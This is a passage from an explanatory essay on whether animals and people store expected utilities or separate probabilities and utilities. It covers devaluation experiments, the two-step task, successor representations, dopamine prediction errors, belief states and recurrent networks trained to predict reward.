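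Other findings make it more likely that the predictions draw on richer information than stored averages. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes reward predictions that depend on beliefs about the animal's current situation. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports dopamine responses in rats to errors in predicting cues that had no value. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) argue more generally that, in every study that has linked dopamine to errors in stored value, the signal might instead reflect errors in predicting particular features of the reward, which are related to its value but distinct from it. For example, a monkey that expects 0.1 ml of blackcurrant juice and gets 0.4 ml has mispredicted the amount of juice as well as its value.

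An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities only by changing a probability or a utility without letting the animal relearn the value from new rewards. An animal that stores only the average will behave as before, while one that stores probabilities and utilities separately can recalculate the average.

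## What can a stored expected utility not do?

A learner that stores only an expected utility may take a long time to correct it when the world changes. Suppose a model-free learner has pulled lever A, which pays 10 coins with probability 0.3, until its stored value is 3. The owner then halves the payoff to 5 coins and puts up a notice about the change. An agent that stores the probability and the payoff separately can replace the 10 with a 5 and calculate 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 before its next pull. The model-free learner still has a 3 and can lower it only by pulling the lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, each pull closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, so after n pulls its value averages

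1.5 + 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ

The stored value of A is 2.22 after seven pulls, just over halfway to its new expected value, and 1.65 after 22. Throughout, the learner overvalues A relative to lever B, which pays 5 coins with probability 0.6 and is now worth twice as much as A.

Suppose the owner instead leaves the payoff at 10 coins and halves the chance of a win to 0.15. The true average is again 1.5, and the model-free learner's value falls along the same average path. An agent with separate entries can calculate 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 at once if it reads the notice. Without a notice, it would detect a changed payoff at its first win, which takes 3.3 pulls on average when the chance of a win is 0.3, but it couldn't detect changed odds from any single pull. An agent that estimates the odds from its own pulls may adjust no faster than the model-free learner, just as the two imaginary monkeys made the same predictions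 about new pictures. So when the odds change, a separate probability is most useful if the agent can learn about the change without pulling that lever, such as from a notice or from another lever that works the same way.

A stored expected utility can also become outdated when a later reward changes. In the earlier example, a button in a hall opened the door to the lever room half the time, and the hall had a value of 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35. Suppose someone carries the learner straight into the lever room after the payoff has halved, and the learner pulls the lever until the room's value falls to 1.5. The hall should now be worth 0.675, but its stored value stays at 1.35 however many more times the learner pulls the lever, because the learner updates the hall's value only when it leaves the hall.

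### Spoiling the food

Experimenters can put a rat in the same position by making a food worthless without letting the rat repeat the action that used to produce it. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation, and Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it with rats in the early 1980s. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, another 2005 paper by Daw, Niv and Dayan, describes a typical experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever that delivers a food pellet to a tray, and then to go to the tray. The experimenters then either feed the rats pellets until they have had enough or make them ill after eating pellets. Afterwards, they let the rats press the lever again but deliver no pellets, since a rat that received some could learn the new value of pressing from experience.

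After moderate training, rats press a lever less if the experimenters have devalued the pellets they earn by pressing. A rat that had stored only the value of pressing would press as much as before, so these rats must have stored more than that. Adams found in 1982 that after extensive training, devaluation makes little difference to how much rats press. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

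Extensive training doesn't always produce habits. Rats that had learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another still responded to devaluation after it. Going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food than pressing, also seems to stay sensitive to devaluation. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the experiment Daw and colleagues show, the effect was statistically reliable only when the data from ordinary rats were pooled with data from two groups with brain lesions.

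The moderately trained rats are good evidence against the claim that brains store only expected utilities. They had one state that connected pressing with pellets and another that recorded how good pellets were, and the second could change without the first changing. But the experiment doesn't show that the connection was a probability. A rat that associated pressing with pellets, without representing how often one led to the other, would also stop pressing.

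Another procedure, contingency degradation, instead changes the connection between pressing and getting a pellet. For example, experimenters may give so many free pellets that pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) lists it with devaluation as a main source of evidence for the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. It is a less clean test of separate storage than devaluation, because the rat experiences the new arrangement, so a model-free learner could gradually adapt to it too.

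### Why have two ways to choose?

More training makes the rats less flexible. Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain has two controllers. One calculates the value of each action by searching through a model of what follows what. The other retrieves a stored value, as a model-free learner does. For each action, the brain uses the less uncertain of the two values.

Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, which is different from risk. An agent that knows a lever pays out exactly half the time faces risk but has no uncertainty in this sense. The two controllers become uncertain for different reasons:

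- The search makes better use of limited experience. Once a rat discovers food in the tray, it can immediately calculate that pressing the lever is worthwhile, whereas stored values need several trials to pass that information back to the lever. But searching is error-prone, and every extra step adds some error.
- Retrieving a stored value involves no search, so it adds no such error. The value itself takes more experience to become accurate.

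Early in training, the search is therefore more reliable. To see how this can change, suppose that long training leaves an uncertainty of 0.010 in what the rat knows for the search and 0.017 in its stored values, and that each step of the search adds 0.005. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so its calculated value has an uncertainty of 0.020, and the rat uses the stored value. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so its calculated value has an uncertainty of 0.015, and the rat uses that. (These numbers are invented, but the paper's simulations show the same pattern.)

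When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each. The theory also assumes that the world may change, so old experience gradually loses relevance and further training can't fully make up for the lack of experience. This harms the stored values more than it harms search, so the rat keeps relying on search.

Brain lesions provide the best evidence that there are two mechanisms. Rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum, or one cut off from its dopamine supply, still respond to devaluation after extensive training. Rats with a damaged prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, don't respond to devaluation even after only moderate training. A single mechanism that became more rigid with practice wouldn't obviously produce both results.

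The idea that uncertainty decides between search and stored values has less support. Daw and colleagues designed the theory to explain known results, and they aimed to reproduce the overall pattern rather than fit the measurements closely. But they also make a new prediction. For some actions, rats respond to devaluation only if they have previously eaten the food in its devalued state, for instance when they were full. The usual explanation is that eating it teaches them what the food is now worth. On the two-controller theory, this experience makes the search more certain, which lets it take over from the stored value. If so, rats whose stored-value system no longer works should respond to devaluation without the experience.

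In this theory, both controllers select actions to obtain the same rewards, and in a familiar task the stored value can be the better guide. The theory therefore also differs from the common view that a primitive, impulsive part of the brain interferes with a rational one.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) tested whether people also use both kinds of value. They gave 17 adults a game with two choices per round. The volunteers first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink pair of options 70 per cent of the time and to a blue pair otherwise, and the other symbol had these odds reversed. The volunteers then chose one of the two options in that pair and either won some money or got nothing.

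The 70 and 30 per cent chances never changed. Each of the four coloured options had its own chance of winning, which drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the volunteers had to keep learning for all 201 rounds. The researchers told them that each symbol led mainly to one colour, but not which colour.

The most informative rounds are those in which a symbol leads to its less common colour. Suppose you choose the left symbol, which normally leads to pink, but you get blue and win. A model-free learner would credit the left symbol with the win and choose it again. A model-based learner would raise its estimate of blue's value and choose the right symbol, which leads to blue more often.

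The table shows the calculation for a simplified game in which each colour has only one option. All values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and the model-free learner updates the value of its first choice directly from the final result.

| After choosing left | Model-free values (left, right) | Model-based values (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, win | 0.60, 0.50: repeat | 0.57, 0.53: repeat |
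| Usual colour, no win | 0.40, 0.50: switch | 0.43, 0.47: switch |
| Unusual colour, win | 0.60, 0.50: repeat | 0.53, 0.57: switch |
| Unusual colour, no win | 0.40, 0.50: switch | 0.47, 0.43: repeat |

In the third row, for example, the win raises the value of blue to 0.6. The left symbol's model-based value is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the right symbol's is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

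The volunteers showed both patterns in their choices. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as the model-free column predicts, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the colour was the usual one. Of the 17 volunteers, 14 showed the general effect of winning, 10 showed the dependence on colour, and 7 showed both. When the researchers fitted a weighted average of the two kinds of value to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

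The model-free part itself combined an immediate and a delayed update to the first choice's value. In the standard model-free rule for this task, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out, the error at the end of a round updates the value of the second choice and, to a smaller extent, that of the first. A parameter λ controls how much of the error reaches the first choice. The volunteers' median λ was 0.57, so at equal learning rates a win that raised the second choice's value by 0.10 would immediately raise the first choice's by 0.057. The first choice's value would catch up in later rounds when that choice led to the now more valuable option.

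The 61 per cent figure need not hold in other versions of the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people no incentive to be model-based, and it also analyses a newer version in which being model-based earns more reward. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the possibility that some apparently model-free choices are repeated action sequences. For example, a person who wins after choosing the left symbol and then a particular pink option might just repeat both choices.

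The model-based part of the result shows only a partial separation of probabilities and utilities. To produce it, a volunteer must keep the chance of reaching blue separate from the value of blue. But blue's value can still be a running average of past wins, without separate records of how likely a win is and how good the money would be.

### One value signal or two?

Daw and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains during the two-step task. Activity in the ventral striatum, the area most closely associated with dopamine and reward prediction errors, reflected a mixture of model-free and model-based values, although the researchers had expected only model-free ones. Volunteers whose choices were more model-based also tended to have more model-based signals in the ventral striatum.

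The brain may use its model to train the stored values. A rat that plans a route to food could store the plan's result and later follow the route without planning again. The stored value would then come from an earlier calculation that used separate probabilities and utilities. This has been suggested but not shown, and the model-based part of the signal may reflect input from the cortex rather than dopamine.

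*Separate encoding of model-based and model-free valuations in the human brain* (2011) reports a clearer division in a different task. It found two simultaneous value signals in people's prefrontal cortex, one that followed a model-free learning rule and one that followed a model-based calculation. Signals for updating the model-free values were in the striatum, and those for the model-based values were in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

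The two studies agree that people's brains contain both kinds of information but differ on how early the brain combines them. Either way, a stored value in someone's brain is no evidence that she lacks separate probabilities and utilities.

### Storing visits instead of values

A learner can also store something between a finished value and a full model. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table of how often the learner should expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, the value of a state s is then the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward:

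V(s) = M(s, s₁) · R(s₁) + M(s, s₂) · R(s₂) + …

R(s₁) is the average reward in state s₁, and M(s, s₁) is the expected number of discounted visits to s₁ for a learner that starts in s and follows its present policy. In terms of probabilities,

M(s, s₁) = P(in s₁ now) + γ · P(in s₁ after one step) + γ² · P(in s₁ after two steps) + …

The formula for V has the same form as the formula for expected utility, with M in place of probability and R in place of utility. If each pull of lever A leads to a state called "win" with probability 0.3, and there is no discounting, the entry in M for "win" is also 0.3. Multiplying it by a reward of 10 gives 3.

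*Reward Bases* derives the table from a full model. If r is the list of rewards in all the states and T is the table of transition probabilities, the list of values is

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

where I stands for the visit that the learner is making now. The learner doesn't have to know T. Each time it moves from one state to another, it can adjust the expected visits for the state it has left, in the same way that a temporal-difference learner adjusts a value.

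This learner can adjust immediately to a change in reward, but not to a change in how likely the hall is to lead to the lever room. Its entry for visits to the lever room from the hall is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the average reward in the lever room is 3, so the hall is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. If the learner finds out in the lever room that the average reward has fallen to 1.5, it can immediately recalculate the hall's value as 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675. If someone instead repairs the button so that it always opens the door to the lever room, the hall is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but a learner that hears about the repair will keep using 0.45 until it has left the hall many more times.

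The separation is therefore only partial. The 0.45 leaves out how good the room is, but it still combines the chance of reaching the room with the delay before getting there. In longer problems the table also depends on the learner's own habits. Suppose that going left leads to a room with two chests, X and Y, and going right leads to a single chest with 5 coins. X has 10 coins and Y is empty, so the learner has always gone left and opened X. If someone then shows it that the 10 coins are now in Y, the table still lists one visit to X and none to Y after going left. The learner therefore values going left at 1 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0 and goes right for 5 coins, although it could go left and get 10 from Y.

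An experiment with 58 people tested whether human choices show these limits. In each of 20 games, the volunteers learned that two starting pictures led, through two middle pictures, to different rewards. The researchers then showed them only the second half of each route, with one change. In some games, the rewards at the ends had swapped places. In others, each middle picture now led to the other one's end. Finally, the volunteers said which starting picture they preferred, without having seen a starting picture since the change. Either change should reverse their preference, but the three kinds of learner would respond differently:

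| What the learner stores | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | No change | No change |
| Expected visits and rewards | Changes preference | No change |
| Full model | Changes preference | Changes preference |

People changed their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards had swapped. They took longer to answer when the routes had swapped. None of the three learners alone fits this result. The researchers explain it with a mixture of the last two, in which people often rely on expected visits but can work out a new route with some effort.

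Because people might simply find new rewards easier to learn than new routes, a second experiment with active choices included a change like the one with the chests. The new information was about rewards, but the old expected visits would still be misleading. The researchers report that its results also supported the successor representation.

In many earlier experiments, a learner that stores expected visits would behave like one that uses a full model. Both would respond to an ordinary devaluation and produce the model-based pattern in the two-step task. So the evidence that rats and people use more than stored values is much stronger than the evidence that they search through a full model.

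Other tests can also tell the two apart. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the idea to animals that explore a place without rewards and later use what they learned. A table of expected visits records where an animal tended to go rather than everywhere it could have gone, so what the animal learns should depend on how it explored. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a proposal for testing learning theories in autism therapy, predicts that someone who relies on expected visits and has had enough of a reward should immediately do less of any well-practised sequence of actions that leads to that reward, but not of a sequence that has recently changed.

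### Dopamine and neutral events

A model-free learner doesn't learn the connection between two events if neither has anything to do with reward. If a tone always comes before a light, and nothing good or bad follows, both have a value of 0, so there are no reward prediction errors to learn from.

Rats learn such connections anyway, as sensory preconditioning shows. In this procedure, experimenters first play the tone before the light, then give food after the light alone. When they later play the tone by itself, the rats look for food, although food has never followed the tone. *Preconditioned cues have no value* describes the tone's value as inferred, meaning that the rat works it out from what it knows about the light rather than storing it with the tone.

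*The Dopamine Prediction Error* reviews experiments in which dopamine neurons also respond to the tone. This helps settle whether the predictions behind the dopamine signal are stored averages of past rewards, which the recordings from monkeys left open. The prediction here can't be such an average, because no reward had ever followed the tone.

Another experiment tested whether dopamine also helps rats to learn the connection in the first place. Rats first learned, without food, that cue A came before cue X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Rats normally learn little about C because A already predicts X. But the researchers had made the dopamine neurons of 18 rats sensitive to light, and they used light to activate these neurons for two seconds when X began. All the rats then learned that X came before sugar pellets. When the researchers later presented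 C, these 18 rats looked for food more often than 19 control rats did.

A model-free account could explain this result if the burst of dopamine acted as a positive reward prediction error and gave C a stored value of its own. To test this, the researchers gave five of the stimulated rats an aversion to the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. These rats then responded to C less than five others did, so C seems to have made the rats expect pellets in particular. The groups were very small, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons between one neutral cue and the next, the rats did not learn the connection between the cues normally.

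*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tested more directly whether dopamine adds value to a cue. Animals will usually work to obtain a cue that has acquired value, but a burst of dopamine didn't make rats work for a cue, even though the cue did make them look for food. The researchers then used an overlearning effect, in which rats respond less after 48 pairings of two neutral cues than after the usual 12. If dopamine added value, extra bursts during the pairings should strengthen the response, but they seemed to speed up the overlearning instead.

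The effect extends beyond food. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) paired two neutral cues and later followed one of them with a mild shock. Rats that had first received a drug blocking either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors learned less about the neutral pairing.

These experiments make it harder to use dopamine as evidence that the brain learns only expected utilities, though they don't refute the evidence that dopamine signals errors in predicting utility. Dopamine neurons may also signal errors in predicting other features of an event. Those errors could train a table of expected visits, since a temporal-difference rule can learn such a table.

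### Are there really two systems?

Collins and Cockburn argue that dividing all learning into model-free and model-based is too crude. They mainly object that researchers often treat each as a single mechanism, when either kind of choice requires many smaller steps.

For example, a rat that goes on pressing after devaluation may look model-free. But it might have a perfectly good model and fail to use it. It may have forgotten that the food is now bad, used the wrong model, or made a mistake in planning. The opposite error is also possible. A rat that had often pressed the lever when full could have stored separate values for pressing when hungry and pressing when full. It would then press less after a large meal without calculating anything. (This explanation works less well when the devaluation depends on an illness that the rat has never had before.)

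People may also use strategies that are neither model-free nor model-based. Someone who repeats her last choice after a win and changes it after a loss needs to remember only the previous round, but a researcher who considers only those two categories would probably classify her as model-free. Fast learning in laboratory games may also depend more on short-term memory than on the slow, dopamine-based learning that the model-free equations are supposed to describe.

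The two kinds of choice also share some parts. Both need a way to decide how rewarding an apple is to a hungry animal and a rule for turning values into actions. A drug that makes people "less model-based" might interfere with their memory of what follows what, their planning or their attention, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

Collins and Cockburn also warn against equating model-free learning with habits. People who respond more to devaluation tend to be more model-based in other tasks, but researchers have had trouble finding a corresponding link between habits and model-free choice. Strong habits are also surprisingly hard to produce in a laboratory, and some habits may not depend on stored values.

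Their criticism weakens the case that stored values control overtrained rats more than it weakens the case for separate probabilities and utilities. A rat may fail to respond to devaluation for many reasons, and a stored value is only one of them. A successful response is harder to explain with a stored value alone. If a rat has never pressed the lever since the food became bad, and has never been in a similar condition before, an average of its past rewards from pressing gives it no reason to stop.

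## What happens when the learner cannot see the state it is in?

A Q-value belongs to a state and an action, so a learner can look it up only if it knows which state it is in. The learner in the earlier examples could always tell the hall from the lever room, but animals are often less sure. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, give the example of a dog whose owner picks up the leash. This usually means a walk, but if the owner keeps his car keys under the leash, he may just be looking for them. The dog sees the same thing in both cases, but the walk is worth much more to it.

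One solution is for the learner to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and to weight the stored values by those probabilities.

### Two settings and two levers

Suppose a machine has a left lever, a right lever and a hidden switch with two settings. In setting 1, the left lever pays 10 coins with probability 0.8 and the right lever pays 10 coins with probability 0.2. In setting 2, the chances are the other way round. If only the next payoff matters, the Q-values are:

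| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 8 |

The learner has these four values but can't see the switch. It starts with a belief of 0.5 in each setting, pulls the left lever and wins nothing. A loss on the left has a probability of 0.2 in setting 1 and 0.8 in setting 2, so by Bayes' rule

P(setting 1 | loss) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

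If the owner flips the switch between pulls one time in ten, the belief in setting 1 before the next pull is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The value of each lever is then the average of its two stored values, weighted by belief:

left: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 2 = 3.56
right: 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 8 = 6.44

One loss on the left lever has raised the right lever's value from 5 to 6.44, although the learner hasn't pulled that lever. A learner that stored a single value of 5 for each lever, with a learning rate of 0.1, would lower the left lever's value to 4.5 and leave the right lever's at 5.

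The learner can also improve its stored values without seeing the switch. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (Babayan, Uchida and Gershman, 2018) explains that the learner can divide each prediction error among the possible states in proportion to their probabilities. If the learner now wins 10 coins on the right, the error is 10 − 6.44 = 3.56. With a learning rate of 0.1, the right lever's value rises by 0.1 × 0.74 × 3.56 = 0.26 for setting 2 and by 0.09 for setting 1.

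Averaging the stored values can go wrong when an action provides information. Suppose a button yields no payoff but lights a lamp that shows the current setting. For an uncertain learner, the lamp would raise the expected payoff of the next pull from 6.44 to 8. A learner that already knew the setting would gain nothing by pressing the button, so the four values for a known setting, and any similar values for the button, do not include this benefit. To include it, the learner must attach values to its beliefs as well as to the settings. The belief-weighted average is exactly right when the learner's actions have no effect on what happens, as in the tasks that Hennig and colleagues studied.

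### Which probabilities become explicit?

The sum 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 2 has the form of an expected utility. The 0.26 is a credence about an unknown part of the world, like the walker's 0.3 for rain, and a stored Q-value takes the place of a utility. The learner can change the 0.26 without changing the 8, and it multiplies the two when it chooses.

But the 8 still combines a 0.8 chance of winning with a payoff of 10. So if the payoff changes, this learner has to relearn its values by pulling the levers, just like one that can see its state. It represents the probabilities of its possible present states explicitly, but its probabilities of future outcomes remain merged with the utilities.

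This division is less clear when the evidence about the state is the reward itself. To interpret its loss, the learner needed to know that a loss on the left has a probability of 0.2 in one setting and 0.8 in the other. So the part that updates beliefs had the chances of winning, even though the part that stores values had merged them with the payoffs. The division is clearer for the walker who judges the chance of rain from the clouds, because she needs to know only how often each kind of cloud accompanies rain. In both cases, forming a belief by Bayes' rule requires a partial model of the world, so the learner is model-free only in how it acquires its values.

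### Surprises that depend on beliefs

If the brain weights stored values by beliefs, dopamine responses should depend on what an animal has reason to believe about its state. *Believing in Dopamine* (Gershman and Uchida, 2019) reviews this idea as part of a wider account in which learners may be uncertain about the state, the values and the best policy. In the machine example, the learner could be uncertain about the machine's setting, how much reward a lever gives in that setting, and which lever to pull.

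In *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time* (2017), Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues compared two tasks that differed only in whether the reward was certain. Mice smelled an odour and then waited between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds for a drop of liquid. In the first task the liquid always came, while in the second it came on nine trials in ten.

In the first task, the reward gets closer as the mouse waits, so the value of waiting rises and a late reward should be less surprising than an early one. In the second task, a long wait is also evidence that no reward is coming. Under the delay distribution that Hennig and colleagues give for this task, the probability that a reward is still coming is 0.90 when the odour appears, 0.84 after 1.8 seconds without a reward, and 0.30 after 2.6 seconds. A late reward should therefore be more surprising than an early one.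 The dopamine responses fitted both predictions, shrinking with the delay in the first task and growing with it in the second. Starkweather and colleagues concluded that the results favour a rule that combines stored values with inference about hidden states.

In a later experiment that Hennig and colleagues describe, researchers inactivated the prefrontal cortex of mice. Dopamine responses in the second task then resembled those in the first, as though the mice no longer allowed for the possibility that the reward wouldn't come. Their expectations about when it would come seemed unaffected. This is some evidence that the brain holds the probability that a reward is coming separately from other parts of the prediction.

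Babayan and colleagues trained 11 mice on a task in which the hidden state determined the size of the reward. Trials came in blocks of five, and the rewards in a block were either all 1 microlitre or all 10 microlitres of sugar water. Both kinds of block began with the same odour and sound, so a mouse had to infer the kind from the first reward. After extensive training, the researchers occasionally included blocks with rewards of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres.

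Suppose a mouse that receives 4 microlitres becomes 90 per cent confident that it is in a small block, while one that receives 8 becomes 90 per cent confident that it is in a large block. The table shows the errors if the same amount arrives on the second trial, compared with those of a learner that stores one average for the odour. (The beliefs are invented, and the single average is the midpoint of the two training amounts.)

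| Reward on both trials | Belief-weighted prediction | Error | Error with a single average of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 | −1.1 | +2.5 |

If a learner keeps a single average, a larger reward always causes a higher prediction error. If a mouse instead holds beliefs about which state it is in, it can be pleasantly surprised by 4 microlitres and disappointed by 8. The dopamine response rose steadily with the amount on the first trial of a block but not on the second, and a model with beliefs fitted this pattern better than one without them. The mice's behaviour also fitted the belief model, as from the second trial to the third they licked more in anticipation after the smaller intermediate rewards and less after the larger ones.

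The states in this experiment differ only in the amount of reward, so a belief about the state is almost the same as a belief about the outcome. Babayan and colleagues acknowledge that the two are closely related. Their result supports the view that the brain keeps separate expectations for small and large blocks rather than a single average, but it provides less evidence about how the brain represents states that differ in other ways.

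Perceptual decisions separate the state from the reward more clearly. *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision* (Lak, Nomoto and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that were rewarded for correctly judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Because a monkey's perception varies, the same display can leave it confident on one trial and unsure on another. The dopamine neurons' responses predicted how accurate the monkey would be from trial to trial, even before it began to make its choice. They wouldn't follow these variations if the neurons used one stored value for each display. They also reflected the size of the reward on offer.

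Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020) gave mice a visual task that required them to combine their confidence in what they saw with what they had learned about the rewards. In the model that fitted the mice's behaviour, the predicted value of a choice is

predicted value = confidence × learned value

Before the outcome, the activity of both midbrain dopamine neurons and medial prefrontal neurons closely matched this product, but only the prefrontal activity played a causal role at that stage. So the experiment supports the idea that the brain multiplies a probability about the present by a stored value, but as in the two-step task, that value can still be a running average of past rewards.

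### Mice that infer which side pays

The machine with two levers closely resembles a task in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025). Five mice could poke their noses into a port on the left or the right. The correct port gave water 75 per cent of the time, and the other never did. After a mouse had earned between 7 and 23 rewards, the correct port switched without any signal.

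In this task, a simple model-free learner is prone to returning to a side that no longer gives rewards. Suppose it wins on the left, wins on the right and then loses on the right. Its value for the right falls but its value for the left does not, so it may switch back. A learner with beliefs takes the win on the right as evidence that the left no longer gives rewards. When mice had recently won at both ports, they changed sides on about 21 per cent of the next trials. The simple learner predicted 43 per cent, and a model that weighted learned values by beliefs predicted 18 per cent.

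However, the choices alone couldn't show which kind of model was right, because more elaborate model-free learners fitted them about as well as the models with beliefs. These included some that adjusted their learning rates or let the value of the unused port gradually decay. The dopamine measurements distinguished the models better. Compared with the simple learner, the two models with beliefs improved the log-likelihood of the measurements (a score for how well a model predicts data) by 119 and 81. None of the other models improved it by more than 23.

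When a mouse changed ports and received water, its dopamine response was larger if it had recently earned more rewards at the port it had just left. Those earlier rewards were evidence that the new port was wrong, so a reward there was more surprising. Most learners without beliefs would show little or no such effect, though one that also adjusts the value of the port it didn't choose can reproduce it. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* uses the same reasoning in another two-choice task with mice, and also finds that inferred states strongly influence dopamine.

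With only five mice, Qü and colleagues couldn't determine what the beliefs were combined with. One of their two successful models learns values and weights them by beliefs. The other computes the chance of reward directly from beliefs and doesn't use prediction errors for learning. Both models fit the measurements, so the measurements are better evidence for beliefs than for stored values.

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that rewards might also change beliefs by a route that doesn't involve dopamine. The paper compares this with the way people behave differently at weekends because they know the situation has changed, without relearning the value of going to work. If an animal can likewise use a reward to infer which situation it is in, without changing what it has learned about each one, its brain must store beliefs and learned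 values at least partly separately.

### Networks trained only to predict value

None of this shows that brains calculate with Bayes' rule. Hennig and colleagues asked whether an artificial network could develop something like beliefs if its only task was to predict future reward. They used recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next in the activity of their units. If zₜ is this activity at time t, and oₜ is what the network has just observed, then

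zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)
value = w · zₜ

where w is a list of weights for turning the activity into a value. A belief state also depends only on the previous belief and the latest observation. But Bayes' rule fixes how a belief changes, whereas the network learns its own f.

The researchers trained 12 networks of 50 units on each of the two tasks from the experiment by Starkweather and colleagues. Each network received two numbers five times per simulated second, one for the odour and one for the reward. It adjusted f and w to reduce its temporal-difference error. The training did not specify which states existed or what the correct beliefs were. After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs, and they showed the same opposite patterns in the two tasks. So the dopamine recordings that seemed to reveal beliefs would look the same if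 the brain had only learned to predict reward from its recent observations.

Next, they used three methods to look for beliefs inside the networks. The exact belief in these tasks is a list of 25 probabilities covering the possible moments in the wait for an odour or a reward.

- They tried to reproduce this list using weighted sums of the network's activity. On new trials, these sums accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in the beliefs in the first task and 67 per cent in the second. Before training, the figures were 38 and 41 per cent.
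- They tried to identify the true state from the activity. This worked almost as well as using the exact beliefs, which are the best possible guide.
- They measured how long the activity took to settle after an odour or a reward. A belief takes longer to settle after an odour, because the reward can take up to 14 steps to arrive, whereas the next odour becomes possible 10 steps after a reward. Every trained network also took longer after an odour, whereas the untrained networks did not show this pattern.

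The networks' activity only partly resembled beliefs. About a third of the variance remained unexplained, and smaller networks had much less belief-like activity. Networks with only two units could still predict value accurately, although their activity matched the 25 probabilities poorly.

Decoding also turned out to be a weak test. The researchers gave some networks suitable random connections and trained only the output weights w. These networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and an observer could decode beliefs from them too. But their activity took about 200 steps to settle after either an odour or a reward, whereas the exact beliefs took 15 after an odour. An observer can therefore decode beliefs from activity that has not adapted to the task. The same caution applies to belief-like activity in language models and other artificial agents.

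The two-unit networks are the best support here for the claim that a learner doesn't need separate probabilities, because they handled a hidden state without anything close to the full belief. The larger networks are evidence against a different claim, that learning from reward alone leaves no information about probabilities inside the learner. But neither result shows whether the larger networks used this information as separate probabilities that they could combine with new values.

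Hennig and colleagues point out that an animal with explicit beliefs could use the same ones to find water when thirsty and food when hungry, without learning a new representation for each goal. They leave open whether their networks could do this. Such networks might not always be able to, because a network trained only to predict value may never distinguish a state that leads to water from one that leads to food if both are worth the same throughout training, just as the learned distribution of rewards merged apple and blackcurrant juice. One could test this by changing what a state is worth, freezing f and retraining only the output weights. If the network's activity contains the full belief, new output weights will be enough.

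### People who add instead of multiplying

An agent may hold explicit beliefs without multiplying them by rewards. The evidence mentioned earlier comes from *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, in which Marion Rouault, Jan Drugowitsch and Etienne Koechlin asked 22 people to choose repeatedly between two slot machines. Before each choice, a screen showed the prize each machine would give if it paid out, from 2 to 10 euros. One machine paid on 80 per cent of rounds and the other on 20 per cent, and they swapped roles without warning every 16 to 28 rounds, so participants had to infer which machine was currently more likely to pay.

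In a neutral version, the offers gave no clue about which machine was more likely to pay. In two other versions, run on separate days, the better payer tended to offer more than the other machine in one and less in the other. When the better payer tended to offer less, a low offer could suggest that a machine was more likely to pay, which helped the researchers distinguish inference from a simple attraction to larger rewards.

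They compared several ways in which people might choose:

- The optimal model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and multiplies each machine's chance of paying by its offer.
- The distortion model does the same, but first applies curves to the probabilities and the amounts of money. A variant also adds values learned from past rewards.
- The mixture model adds a belief to a measure of reward, without multiplying them.

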